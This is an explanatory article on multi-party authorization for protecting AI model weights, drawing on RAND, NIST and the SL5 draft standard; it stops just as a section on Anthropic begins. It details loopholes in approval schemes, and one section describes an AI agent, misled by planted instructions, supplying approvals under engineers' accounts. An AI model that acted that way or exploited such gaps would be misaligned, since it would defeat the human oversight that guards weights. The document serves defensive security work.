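# Multi-party authorization for access to AI model weights, and independent verification of the approvers

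## Model weights, logins and permissions

Multi-party authorization requires a set number of different people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Several proposals for protecting the most capable AI systems would apply this requirement to the systems' weights, the files that hold what a model has learned, so that nobody could read, copy or move them alone. How much protection this gives depends on how the computer that counts the approvals identifies the approvers. In many companies, one login service identifies everybody.

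### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the many numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. The weights and the architecture, the fixed structure the numbers fit into, are the only parts of a model needed to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Without the weights, rebuilding such a model takes computing power, training data and the developer's accumulated technique. Someone who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The report put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).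 These figures are two years old, but training costs so much more than running a model that the exact numbers hardly matter.

One copy is enough because a copied file is as good as the original and the developer cannot take it back. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen research know-how. A secret training recipe is useful only to a thief with the hardware, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief can reuse it for every later model. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without doing any research. The thief also avoids the developer's safeguards, since monitoring requests and closing the accounts of abusive users work only while requests pass through the developer's own servers. RAND counted at least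 one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The defender therefore has to guard every copy. A thief who finds a forgotten backup on a weakly protected server can steal the weights without breaking into the main store, and RAND lists such copies among the ways thieves can reach the weights.

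The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) take up terabytes, and RAND expects this to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. An engineer can memorise the idea behind an architecture, but not the weights. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a thief who can send out ten megabits a second without attracting notice needs a little over nine days for each terabyte. Some of the experts RAND interviewed therefore wanted hard limits on how fast data can leave any machine that holds weights, and thought that legitimate work would barely suffer. Others called such limits ineffective and very harmful to that work. Neither size nor a speed limit does much to stop an employee whose job includes large transfers. Still, a transfer of several terabytes is conspicuous, which makes it a natural point to ask for somebody's approval.

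### Four kinds of access

"Access to the weights" means at least four separate permissions, and an approval rule may cover only some of them.

Most people use a model through an interface. They send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, and the weights stay on those servers. Misuse of this kind of access is a separate problem from theft of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, proposes monitoring and restrictions on who may use a model to address misuse, and security measures to address theft. The two problems overlap somewhat, since RAND's catalogue of attacks includes attempts to reconstruct a model from its outputs.

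Reading the weights directly means that a person, or a program they control, can open the file and see the numbers. The software that answers customers needs to do this all day. Researchers often want to do it too, but RAND judges that most uses do not require free read access and that developers can offer interfaces that resist copying. A researcher would submit a job and receive the results without ever holding the file. Shah and colleagues also want ordinary work to run through hardened interfaces, so that fewer people need the power to reach the weights unilaterally. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have that power. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

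Copying the weights creates another file, while moving them sends the existing file somewhere else, such as a new data centre. On an ordinary computer, either one hardly differs from reading the weights, because a program that can read a file can also write it out again. Separating them from reading requires an interface built for that purpose.

The last kind of access is the power to change the code or settings that protect the weights. An administrator may have this power without ever opening the file. But anyone who can add a name to the list of permitted readers, or replace the interface with one that can export the weights, can obtain every other kind of access. A list of the people "with access to the weights" may well leave these administrators out.

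### Who are you, and what may you do?

Each of these permissions depends on authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines what their account may do. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes many of the country's technical standards, defines authentication as proof that a person possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or physical device, that belongs to a particular account. It describes authorization as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes by looking at the account's attributes.

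Authorization inherits any mistake made at login. If a stranger logs in as a senior engineer, the authorization software finds the engineer's name on its list and grants the request, as designed. Approvals are part of authorization, so they have the same weakness, because the software counts approving accounts, whoever is using them.

Large organisations usually use single sign-on, in which one login at an identity provider opens many systems, instead of having each system authenticate users itself. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out the rules for passing a login from one system to another, which NIST calls federation. NIST's chapter *General-Purpose IdPs* gives the order of events.

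Suppose that an engineer wants to open a system that stores weights, and that she carries a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop. The device holds a private key, a secret number that can produce digital signatures. A matching public key can check those signatures but cannot make them. As NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes such devices, the private key stays on the authenticator. Before the first login the company has created an account for her at the identity provider and registered her public key there, and the weight store has received a different public key, the one that checks the identity provider's own signatures. An ordinary login then runs like this:

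1. The engineer opens the weight store in her browser. She has no session there, so the weight store sends the browser to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider issues a challenge, which is a fresh random value.
3. She presses the button on her security key, and the device signs the challenge. The press makes it harder for malicious software on her laptop to log in without her knowledge.
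4. The identity provider checks the signature against the public key on her account and confirms that the account is active.
5. The identity provider creates an assertion, a message stating that this user has logged in, marks it for the weight store, and signs it with its own private key.
6. The browser carries the assertion to the weight store.
7. The weight store checks the identity provider's signature and opens a session in the engineer's name.

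By design, the weight store does not authenticate the engineer directly. Her device sends its signature to the identity provider, and the weight store receives only the identity provider's signature. NIST defines federation as authenticating someone to a system "without the RP directly verifying the subscriber's authenticators", where the RP, or relying party, is the system that accepts the assertion. A message with the right signature, name and destination therefore opens a session even if nobody has authenticated, which makes identity providers attractive targets for attackers. NIST also defines a stricter form, in which the accepting system verifies an authenticator of its own as well as the assertion, but ordinary single sign-on omits that step.

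An assertion can also carry attributes beyond the user's name. According to NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, accepting systems often use these attributes to work out the user's privileges. In companies that do this, the identity provider establishes who the user is and determines much of what they may do.

Single sign-on is still useful because it lets a company manage its accounts in one place, so an employee who leaves loses access everywhere at once. RAND includes it among the most basic measures it recommends. But NIST observes that many systems in practice accept logins from only one identity provider, so a company that follows the standard advice may rely on a single service to control logins to every sensitive account.

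The identity provider's signing key needs protection, and so do the keys that encrypt stored weights. Organizations commonly keep such keys in a hardware security module, which NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry defines as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic work itself. A program sends the module data to sign or decrypt and gets the result back without ever receiving the key, so a thief who copies the server's disk doesn't get the key either. However, a thief who controls a program with permission to use the module doesn't need the key, because the module will sign or decrypt whatever that program submits. The Australian government's entry of the same name lists digital identity and payment systems among the common uses. RAND would like similar devices for AI, with an interface suited to running models.

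### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by its ability to withstand the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Attack | Approximate scale of the operation | Matching security level |
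|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart it |
| OC2, professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, some infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most of it |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart it |
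| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as intercepted communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of it |
| OC5, top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

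The levels are cumulative, each including the measures of those below it. The wording is weaker for the top level because in 2024 RAND held that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks and says they are not meant as a compliance standard. The lists are based on interviews with several dozen experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. The most optimistic view was that SL3's measures would suffice against every attacker, and the most pessimistic was that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is a useful shorthand for how hard an attacker is trying, but it does not measure how often such attackers succeed.

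RAND first lists multi-party authorization at SL3. The first two threats it addresses both fall under OC3. One is the insider, such as a disgruntled researcher or an employee under pressure from someone outside. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Even a perfect login system doesn't stop insiders, because they are using their own accounts and have permission. The other threat is an outsider who uses a stolen account or an employee's compromised laptop, and so gains that employee's permissions. RAND treats the two threats together because measures that restrain insiders also restrain anyone who can pass for one.

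A required second approval is an obstacle for both the insider and the outsider. The insider has to persuade, bribe or threaten a colleague into approving, and the colleague may report the attempt. The outsider has to take over a second account, and whether the same attack will work again depends on how the two accounts log in.

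## What counts as multi-party authorization

Where multi-party authorization requires two people, older writing calls it the two-person rule, two-person control or dual authorization. The name alone does not settle whether the rule would stop a thief. Suppose a developer wants to apply such a rule to copying a model's weights to a new data centre. It has to decide six things:

- The action. "Copy this file to that data centre" is clear enough to enforce. But a rule on copying does little if the same engineer can read the file without approval.
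- The requester, the person or program that asks for the action.
- The approvers. They must be different people, and the system recognises them from an approver roster, a stored list of the approvers and of the keys or accounts that identify each one.
- The quorum, which engineers write as m-of-n: m approvals from a pool of n people entitled to give them.
- The enforcement point, the component that counts the approvals and releases or withholds the weights. If the engineer can run the copy command without going through it, the approvals are only paperwork.
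- The expiry, the moment when an approval lapses.

Older versions of the rule lacked some of these parts, and a few of them failed for that reason.

### Bank vaults, missile silos and the NSA

In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes that needed two different keys. According to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the company kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. A career criminal got a wax impression of one key through a contact inside the company, and took an impression of the other himself because an employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard. The locks could check only the keys, so the copies worked, and one box reached France about forty pounds (18 kilograms) underweight.

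In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe-deposit boxes never to keep a customer's key, and to have two people present whenever they opened or closed the vault. The committee was mostly worried about lawsuits from customers who said that something was missing from a box.

Multi-party authorization was already an old idea when the United States applied it to nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum accompanied by a paper from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Wiesner's first objective was protection against "actions by an individual psychotic". On some of these locks, two people each set half of a new code. The Air Force also has no-lone zones around nuclear weapons, which nobody may enter without a second authorized person. According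 to Pedersen, Air Force instructions require both people to know the task and to be able to spot an incorrect or unlawful act quickly.

The principle entered computer security as "separation of privilege", one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Separation of privilege is broader than multi-party authorization, since any two conditions satisfy it, including two checks made by software. In multi-party authorization, the conditions are the decisions of different people.

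The best-known failure to apply a two-person rule came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave classified documents to the press. That June, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013), the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the NSA was considering a rule that would pair up employees before they could open classified documents. A month later he announced that the agency had a "two-man rule". According to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms stayed locked unless a team of two went in. Alexander said that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix and that some small ones had only one administrator. At those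 sites, a two-person rule stops the work unless the agency brings in someone else.

Three years later, the rule was still incomplete. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34 of its 40 post-Snowden security initiatives. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, reported on seven initiatives it considered higher-risk and judged two effective, two partly implemented and three ineffective. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partly implemented. Inspectors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. At those three sites, it took two people to get through the door, but once inside, one could reach the equipment whenever the other looked away, because the rule was enforced at the door and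 not at the racks.

### Dual authorization in NIST's standards

NIST has a general requirement for dual authorization, control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for computer systems. The current text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization" for privileged commands or other actions that it chooses itself, and two authorized individuals must approve each one. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. An earlier version, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, waived the requirement when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. The current text only asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two approvals in such cases, so each organisation has to decide what it will do in an emergency.

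SP 800-172 is a stricter set of requirements for sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems, where that information belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. The 2021 edition, as worded in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, already required dual authorization for "critical or sensitive" operations affecting this information. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, a draft of the next edition, state that dual authorization reduces the risk from insiders, "including adversaries who have obtained credentials". This matches RAND's reasoning about the insider and the outsider with a stolen account. It rests on the unstated assumption that the thief has not obtained both sets of credentials at once.

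Pillitteri and Ross (2026) published the final edition under the same title in May. NIST does not expect federal agencies to select every requirement in it. Agencies impose such requirements on contractors through contracts, grants or other agreements, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An AI company without such an agreement can treat the text as advice.

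Of the six parts, NIST's dual-authorization text specifies an action (or leaves a blank for one), a quorum and a mechanism to enforce it. It does not specify whether the requester may be one of the two individuals, how long an approval lasts, or how the mechanism verifies that two accounts belong to two different people, so a company could meet the wording with either a strong rule or a weak one.

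### Safeguards that look similar

Multi-factor authentication requires several proofs of identity from a single person, such as a password and a hardware key. A dishonest administrator can pass it without anyone's help, because the administrator's proofs of identity are genuine. The NSA pursued two-person access for its machine rooms and "two-stage authentication" for its administrators as separate initiatives.

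Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people. AC-5, the relevant control in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, gives the example of security staff who administer access controls but not the audit of them. This makes abuse harder to hide, but each step may still need only one person. If one team writes the tool that transfers weights and another team runs it, a member of the second team can still run it alone. The term causes some confusion because it can also mean two-person control. Pedersen notes that the computer industry uses it this way, and that banks likewise say "segregation of duties" for procedures in which two employees must complete a transaction together.

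Code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it enters the shared code, comes closer. If the system that stores the code refuses any change without another person's approval, review is multi-party authorization for changing the code. It does not cover running the code, so an engineer needs no further approval to copy the weights with an ordinary file-copying program that has passed review. NIST has a separate control for changes, CM-5(4), which sets stricter requirements for the people involved. The text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* calls for two qualified individuals with the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

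Some designs go further than review. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators each make the same change on separate copies of a computer system, and ISE-T accepts the change only if the two versions match. The researchers asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system, however they liked. Every user chose a different back door or a different place for it, so ISE-T detected them all. The users were not working together, though, and two administrators who agreed on the same back door would get it through.

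Finally, a second person can be physically present while the first one works. The second person can then see what is happening and object, which a remote approver cannot do. But unless a lock or a program also requires the second person's action, the first can carry on regardless. Requiring two people in a server room protects against theft of the hardware and tampering with it, but it does not cover administrators who log in from elsewhere. Since people mostly reach weights over a network, remote access needs a separate rule.

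### How many approvers

An m-of-n quorum sets two thresholds. A thief has to win over, deceive or impersonate at least m approvers. A saboteur who wants to block a legitimate request, such as an urgent transfer, has to control at least n − m + 1 approvers. If they all refuse, at most m − 1 are left, which is too few to approve the request.

| Rule | Approvers a thief needs (m) | Approvers a saboteur needs (n − m + 1) | Approvers who can be away (n − m) | Different groups that could approve |
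|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

A 2-of-2 rule is awkward for everyday use because either approver can veto any request, and work stops when one of them is ill. Adding a third approver removes the single veto, and a thief still needs two approvals. But the thief can now choose from three pairs of approvers, and will presumably pick the easiest. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the pool. Under a 2-of-20 rule, blocking a request takes 19 refusals, so the rule will almost never hold up work, but a thief can choose from 190 pairs.

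When m of n approvers must agree, m bad approvers can authorize a theft and n − m + 1 can block legitimate access. These two thresholds add up to n + 1, so for a given n, each increase of one in m means theft takes one more bad approver and obstruction takes one fewer. To withstand t bad approvers on both counts, a company needs m to be at least t + 1, so that they cannot approve a theft by themselves, and n − m to be at least t, so that the others can still reach the quorum without them. This requires n to be at least 2t + 1. The smallest schemes that qualify are 2-of-3 for one bad approver and 3-of-5 for two.

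Quorums in practice can be higher. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has split a recovery key among trusted outsiders and, according to Pedersen, needs at least five of them to rebuild it. For model weights, a sensible number depends on how often the action happens. Five approvals might be tolerable for a transfer that happens twice a year, but few teams would accept five for every experiment.

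However, the thresholds are based on the number of people, and an attacker may compromise several people in one operation. They also depend on the system counting people correctly, which is harder than it sounds.

### Hard cases

Administrators often have one account for email and ordinary work and another for privileged work. If the roster lists both, one person can supply two approvals and satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone. Limits on individual accounts do not prevent this. Ross and Pillitteri note the same gap in a cap on simultaneous sessions, which does not address one user working through several accounts. The remedy is a roster that lists people, with all of a person's accounts under one entry, and an enforcement point that counts the entries. Two people who share an account count as a single approver. That is safer than counting one person twice, but nobody can tell afterwards which of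 them approved.

A multi-party rule is weaker by one person if the requester counts as an approver. If the rule requires two approvals, a dishonest engineer needs one accomplice when she can approve her own request and two when she can't. Both arrangements count as multi-party authorization because they involve more than one person, provided the company knows which one it has. A rule that requires only one approval does not count if the requester can give it.

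Excluding the requester also reduces the number of people needed to block a request when the requester is one of the approvers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, both remaining approvers must agree, so either can block the request. A 3-of-5 rule becomes 3-of-4, which two people can block, and a 2-of-2 rule becomes impossible to satisfy. A company whose approvers also make requests should therefore have at least one more approver than it would need if they didn't.

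A manager and a subordinate count as two approvers under every counting rule, but they may not make two independent decisions. The subordinate may approve whatever the manager asks for, out of trust or worry about the next performance review, and the manager may have chosen the subordinate for the roster. Two people who work together are also easier to find and threaten together. Pedersen recounts the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which a gang took control of the homes of a bank official and his supervisor on the same night, held their relatives, and sent both men to work the next day. The two had keys to the vault, and the gang left with £26.5 million. Their reporting relationship mattered less in that case than the gang's ability to reach both homes in one evening. Requiring at least one approver from outside the requester's reporting line helps against pressure from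 a manager and, if that person works somewhere else, may make it slightly harder to coerce both approvers. Small teams may not have anyone suitable.

Standing approvals are probably the easiest way to comply with a multi-party authorization rule while defeating its purpose. If two colleagues approve an engineer's access to the weights for a project in January and the permission is still open in June, she can copy the file then without anyone else's agreement, and so can anyone who has stolen her account since. A short expiry reduces the time available for this, but an approval that lasts an hour can still cover any number of copies made within the hour. A stricter rule ties each approval to one file, one destination and one use.

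Nobody could run the servers that answer customers if every read of the weights needed approval from several people. The developer can require approval when somebody starts such a service or changes its code, but the reads themselves fall outside the rule.

### Requests from AI agents

Many engineers now let an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, work under their own accounts. Suppose such an agent asks to copy the weights to another cluster. A program can in principle be a requester, but because this one uses an engineer's account, the approvers see a request from a colleague they know. Neither they nor the enforcement point can tell whether she asked for the copy, the agent misunderstood its task, or an outsider planted instructions in a document the agent read. If the requester counts towards the quorum, the agent has also supplied one approval that no person decided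 to give.

The problem is worse when the engineer also approves other people's requests. Pressing the button on her security key at login shows only that she was present at that moment. An agent that controls her browser can click "approve" hours later. If her colleague uses the same agent, one misled model could supply both approvals required by a 2-of-3 rule, and the log would attribute them to two people.

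NIST's texts do not directly address whether software can request or approve access. The requirement in the 2025 draft refers to "two authorized individuals", which most readers would take to mean people, and has no provision for software in either role. The control for changes, CM-5(4), also makes the two individuals accountable for the change, and it is hard to see how a program could be accountable. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a set of controls for frontier AI development that builds on SP 800-53, comes closer by listing "AI as Insider Threat" among the additional assumptions users can select. In Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah and colleagues likewise propose treating a model much like an untrusted insider. A company that takes this view has good reason to keep AI agents out of the quorum, because multi-party authorization exists largely to restrain insiders.

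Software can be useful as an extra condition. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for programs that hold one of the keys, and a program that rejects any transfer to an unlisted destination will do so at any hour, regardless of pressure from a manager. This check should be required in addition to the human quorum, because counting it as one of the m approvals would let a thief succeed with one fewer human approval. The agent needs its own account, so that its requests show both its name and the name of the person responsible for it, and that account should not be on the roster. Approvers also need an approval method that an agent on the same laptop cannot operate, such as a fresh press of a security key for each approval.

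## What proposals and AI companies require

RAND's 2024 report reserves approval by several people for rarer actions that could do more damage, such as copying the whole weight file or changing the code that protects it. For everyday work, it relies mostly on software that limits how much a user can take out. The detailed rules are in an appendix and are voluntary. A cross-industry group has since drafted a standard for RAND's top security level, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has announced a two-party rule for its own weights.

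### Reading the weights

RAND's SL2 list requires a hardware security key for "sensitive interactions", meaning direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, or to any code or settings that affect security. The user must present the key every time, or at least whenever more than a short period (RAND suggests 60 seconds) has passed since the last authentication. These requirements still allow one person to act alone.

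At SL3 even authorized users lose the power to open the file directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface instead:

- Reviewed functions. The security team certifies a small set of functions as hard to abuse. Customers' software sends text and gets text back, while researchers who train the model further can pass data forwards through it and corrections backwards.
- Capped output. Researchers run whatever code they like, in an environment that lets very little data out.
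- An isolated room. Researchers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

Certifying a function takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the weight file. A function that returns one weight by its position would pass that check, but an engineer could call it repeatedly until she had all the weights.

RAND also caps the number of people who hold the three broadest kinds of access at SL3.

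| Access | Maximum number of people | What restrains a dishonest user |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with capped output | 100 | The limit on data leaving the environment |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | No connections, and no devices in or out |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | Several people's approval of each copy |

The number of accounts matters when output is capped, because each researcher's quota adds to the total that can leave. As examples, RAND suggests letting out less than 1 percent of the weights' size a year in total, and giving each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits conflict for a one-terabyte model, where 1 percent is ten gigabytes a year and a single researcher's quota allows twelve.

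Under the quotas alone, 50 accounts working together could take out a terabyte in 20 months. RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief could make do with a less precise copy or only part of the model. On that assumption, one researcher would still need more than eight years, but 50 accounts would need only two months. Personal quotas therefore protect well against a lone dishonest researcher, but much less against an attacker who controls the login system and can use every account. The limit on total output is the main protection against that attacker.

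SL3 also requires that access permissions expire unless someone renews them, and that security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead. RAND accepts that this review may cause a significant delay, and it exempts responses to customers' requests. The reviewer is in effect a second approver, probably from outside the requester's department, but RAND lists the review separately from multi-party authorization and doesn't specify how many reviewers must approve.

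Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, and only the cap of 20 on copying comes close. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, so the dispute over how far to cut access depends partly on whether those interfaces can support the work that people now do with full access. RAND concedes that many current workflows don't fit them, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model). A company that depends on such software would have to rebuild it or move its researchers into isolated rooms.

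The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most, so the report gives no basis for ranking a second approval against, for example, a cap on output.

### Copying the weights

A developer sometimes needs another full copy of a model, for example to open a new data centre. At SL3, RAND wants several people to approve each such copy, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, which stay inside the access-control system, and the developer monitors and records the copying. Engineers may not make extra copies for convenience, although SL2 allows this if every copy has the same protection.

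Tying an approval to a fixed number of copies avoids the main weakness of standing approvals, which is that somebody can reuse them months later. RAND does not specify how many approvers "multiple people" means, whether the requester counts as one of them, or whether they come from the 20 people who can make copies.

If a rule requires two approvals and the 20 people with copying rights are also the approvers, a thief can choose from 190 pairs of approvers. If one of the two must be a particular executive, only 19 pairs remain, and all of them include that executive. But the executive can then block any copy alone, and the work stops while he or she is unreachable unless the company names a deputy. An outsider can also identify the executive more easily than the engineers on a list of approvers.

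A dishonest executive would be a harder problem, since junior colleagues may not feel able to refuse their requests. RAND addresses this only at SL4, where employees get clear instructions on reporting suspected illegitimate access, including whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. It would make sense to issue the same instructions at SL3, where the executive first becomes a required approver.

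### Changing the protective code

RAND uses the term "multiparty authorization" for changes to sensitive code. At SL3, at least two people must approve each update, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass them. Its three examples of a bypass are a "force submit" feature that pushes a change through without review, direct access to the files without the standard tools, and an existing flaw in the system. A company that keeps a force option for urgent repairs fails this condition even if nobody uses it.

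The wording "approved by at least two people" does not specify whether the author of a change counts as one of them. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and putting it into effect, so that others have time to notice it.

RAND applies a stricter rule to the interface's code than many companies would apply to the rest of their software. This makes sense because the interface provides most of the protection at SL3, so the approvals that protect its code matter as much as those that protect the weight file.

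### Rooms and isolated networks

At SL4, the weights are kept in a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre, physically separate from everything else. RAND recommends guards and electronic systems at every entrance, arranged so that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can reach the hardware without further approval or validation. Two employees working together could get around an ordinary two-person rule, but at SL4 they would still face a third check.

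RAND's estimates of how easily attackers recruit insiders help to explain the extra check. Its experts estimated the chance that one attacker of a given class would succeed against one arbitrary target. For bribery or persuasion, they put it at 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate (OC3) and more than 80 percent for a top-priority state operation (OC5), and they gave the same ranges for extortion. Planting a candidate whom the company then hires is harder for a syndicate, with at most a 20 percent chance, but the chance rises to 40 to 60 percent at OC4 and more than 80 percent at OC5. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion and do not give the chance of recruiting two approvers at once, but an attacker with good odds of recruiting one employee can presumably try for another.

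SL5 adds requirements that nobody, however senior, interact with the system alone and that armed guards protect the area at all times. RAND also recommends physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, presumably including approvers, to make them harder to threaten.

One of RAND's two storage designs for SL5 is a network with no outside connections. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, including paper documents, and RAND expects this to happen rarely. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month, and each storage device must hold at most one hundredth of the full weights.

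For a one-terabyte model, then, a device could hold no more than ten gigabytes. A thief would need to carry out a hundred devices over at least 20 months, with several people approving the removals. If a tenth of the data is enough to be useful, the thief needs ten devices and two months. That is still slow, but the company could no longer rely on the monthly limit alone, so the approvers' judgement matters a good deal.

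RAND's other design would remove the need for approvers. The weights would stay inside a device similar to a hardware security module but built for AI. The device could run the model and train it further, but it would have no function for releasing the weights, so no quorum could release them. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, though it knew of no existing implementation in 2024. RAND left open whether such devices should be able to copy weights to one another, for instance to add capacity quickly. If they could, the company would again have to decide who may approve a copy.

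### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND described Security Level 5 (SL5) as out of reach. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group is a project inside an American non-profit organisation and brings together AI company staff, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers. It released version 0.1 of its first draft standard in March 2026. The draft consists of additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

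*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps NIST's dual-authorization control and adds guidance for model weights. Under this guidance, the company still chooses which actions the control covers, but should emphasize operations involving the protected models "or cryptographic keys protecting them". The keys matter because an engineer who can use the decryption key on her own can decrypt a copy of the weights without anyone's approval.

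The Task Force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by their access, and at least one of the two people required for an operation on the weights must be a custodian from the highest level. RAND requires an executive for each copy, whereas the Task Force requires someone the company has vetted especially closely. Custodians fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews them and their referees. It screens them again every 13 months and intensively monitors their work on sensitive systems. RAND's SL3 list, though written for a lower security level, asks for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights.

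The custodian rule is ambiguous and may leave a loophole. Thiergart and colleagues require a custodian to "participate" in the authorization but do not specify that the custodian must be someone other than the requester. Custodians are the people most likely to work on the weights, and one who wanted to move a model could satisfy this wording by getting the other approval from a less thoroughly vetted colleague.

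Thiergart and colleagues' draft allows two methods of enforcement and counts them equally. In a multi-party authorization workflow, software collects approvals and then permits the action, so the control depends on the software identifying the approvers correctly. With cryptographic split knowledge, different people hold parts of a secret and nobody holds the whole, so the approvers have to supply the parts they hold.

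Much of the draft covers physical security. All equipment must be in "Red Zones", which are secure areas with continuous walls and no wireless devices. Only custodians may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below custodian. Read literally, the rules would not allow a vendor and one escort to be there alone, because only the escort is authorized.

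Inside these areas, computers with direct access to the weights form separate networks called Weight Enclaves. They run only code that the company has tested and signed, and engineers may not write and run code in them interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth makes it infeasible to send the weights out over the network. Larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media, so someone has to prepare and carry a shipment to move a complete model to another site. That shipment would be a natural point to require dual authorization, though Thiergart and colleagues do not name it as an action that requires it.

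Thiergart and colleagues support dual authorization partly because private companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can. They list as an open question whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 or whether governments have to help. If vetting is as limited as they fear, requiring a second person partly makes up for knowing too little about the first, although the second person was selected through the same vetting.

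Version 0.1 also describes misaligned or compromised AI models as "a distinct form of insider threat" and predicts that measures against states will help to contain them, but it includes no measures specific to such models. It gives no guidance on whether an AI agent may request an operation on the weights, or on how the company should keep agents away from the approvers' accounts.

### What Anthropic has said

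Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to model capabilities through a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model did not.

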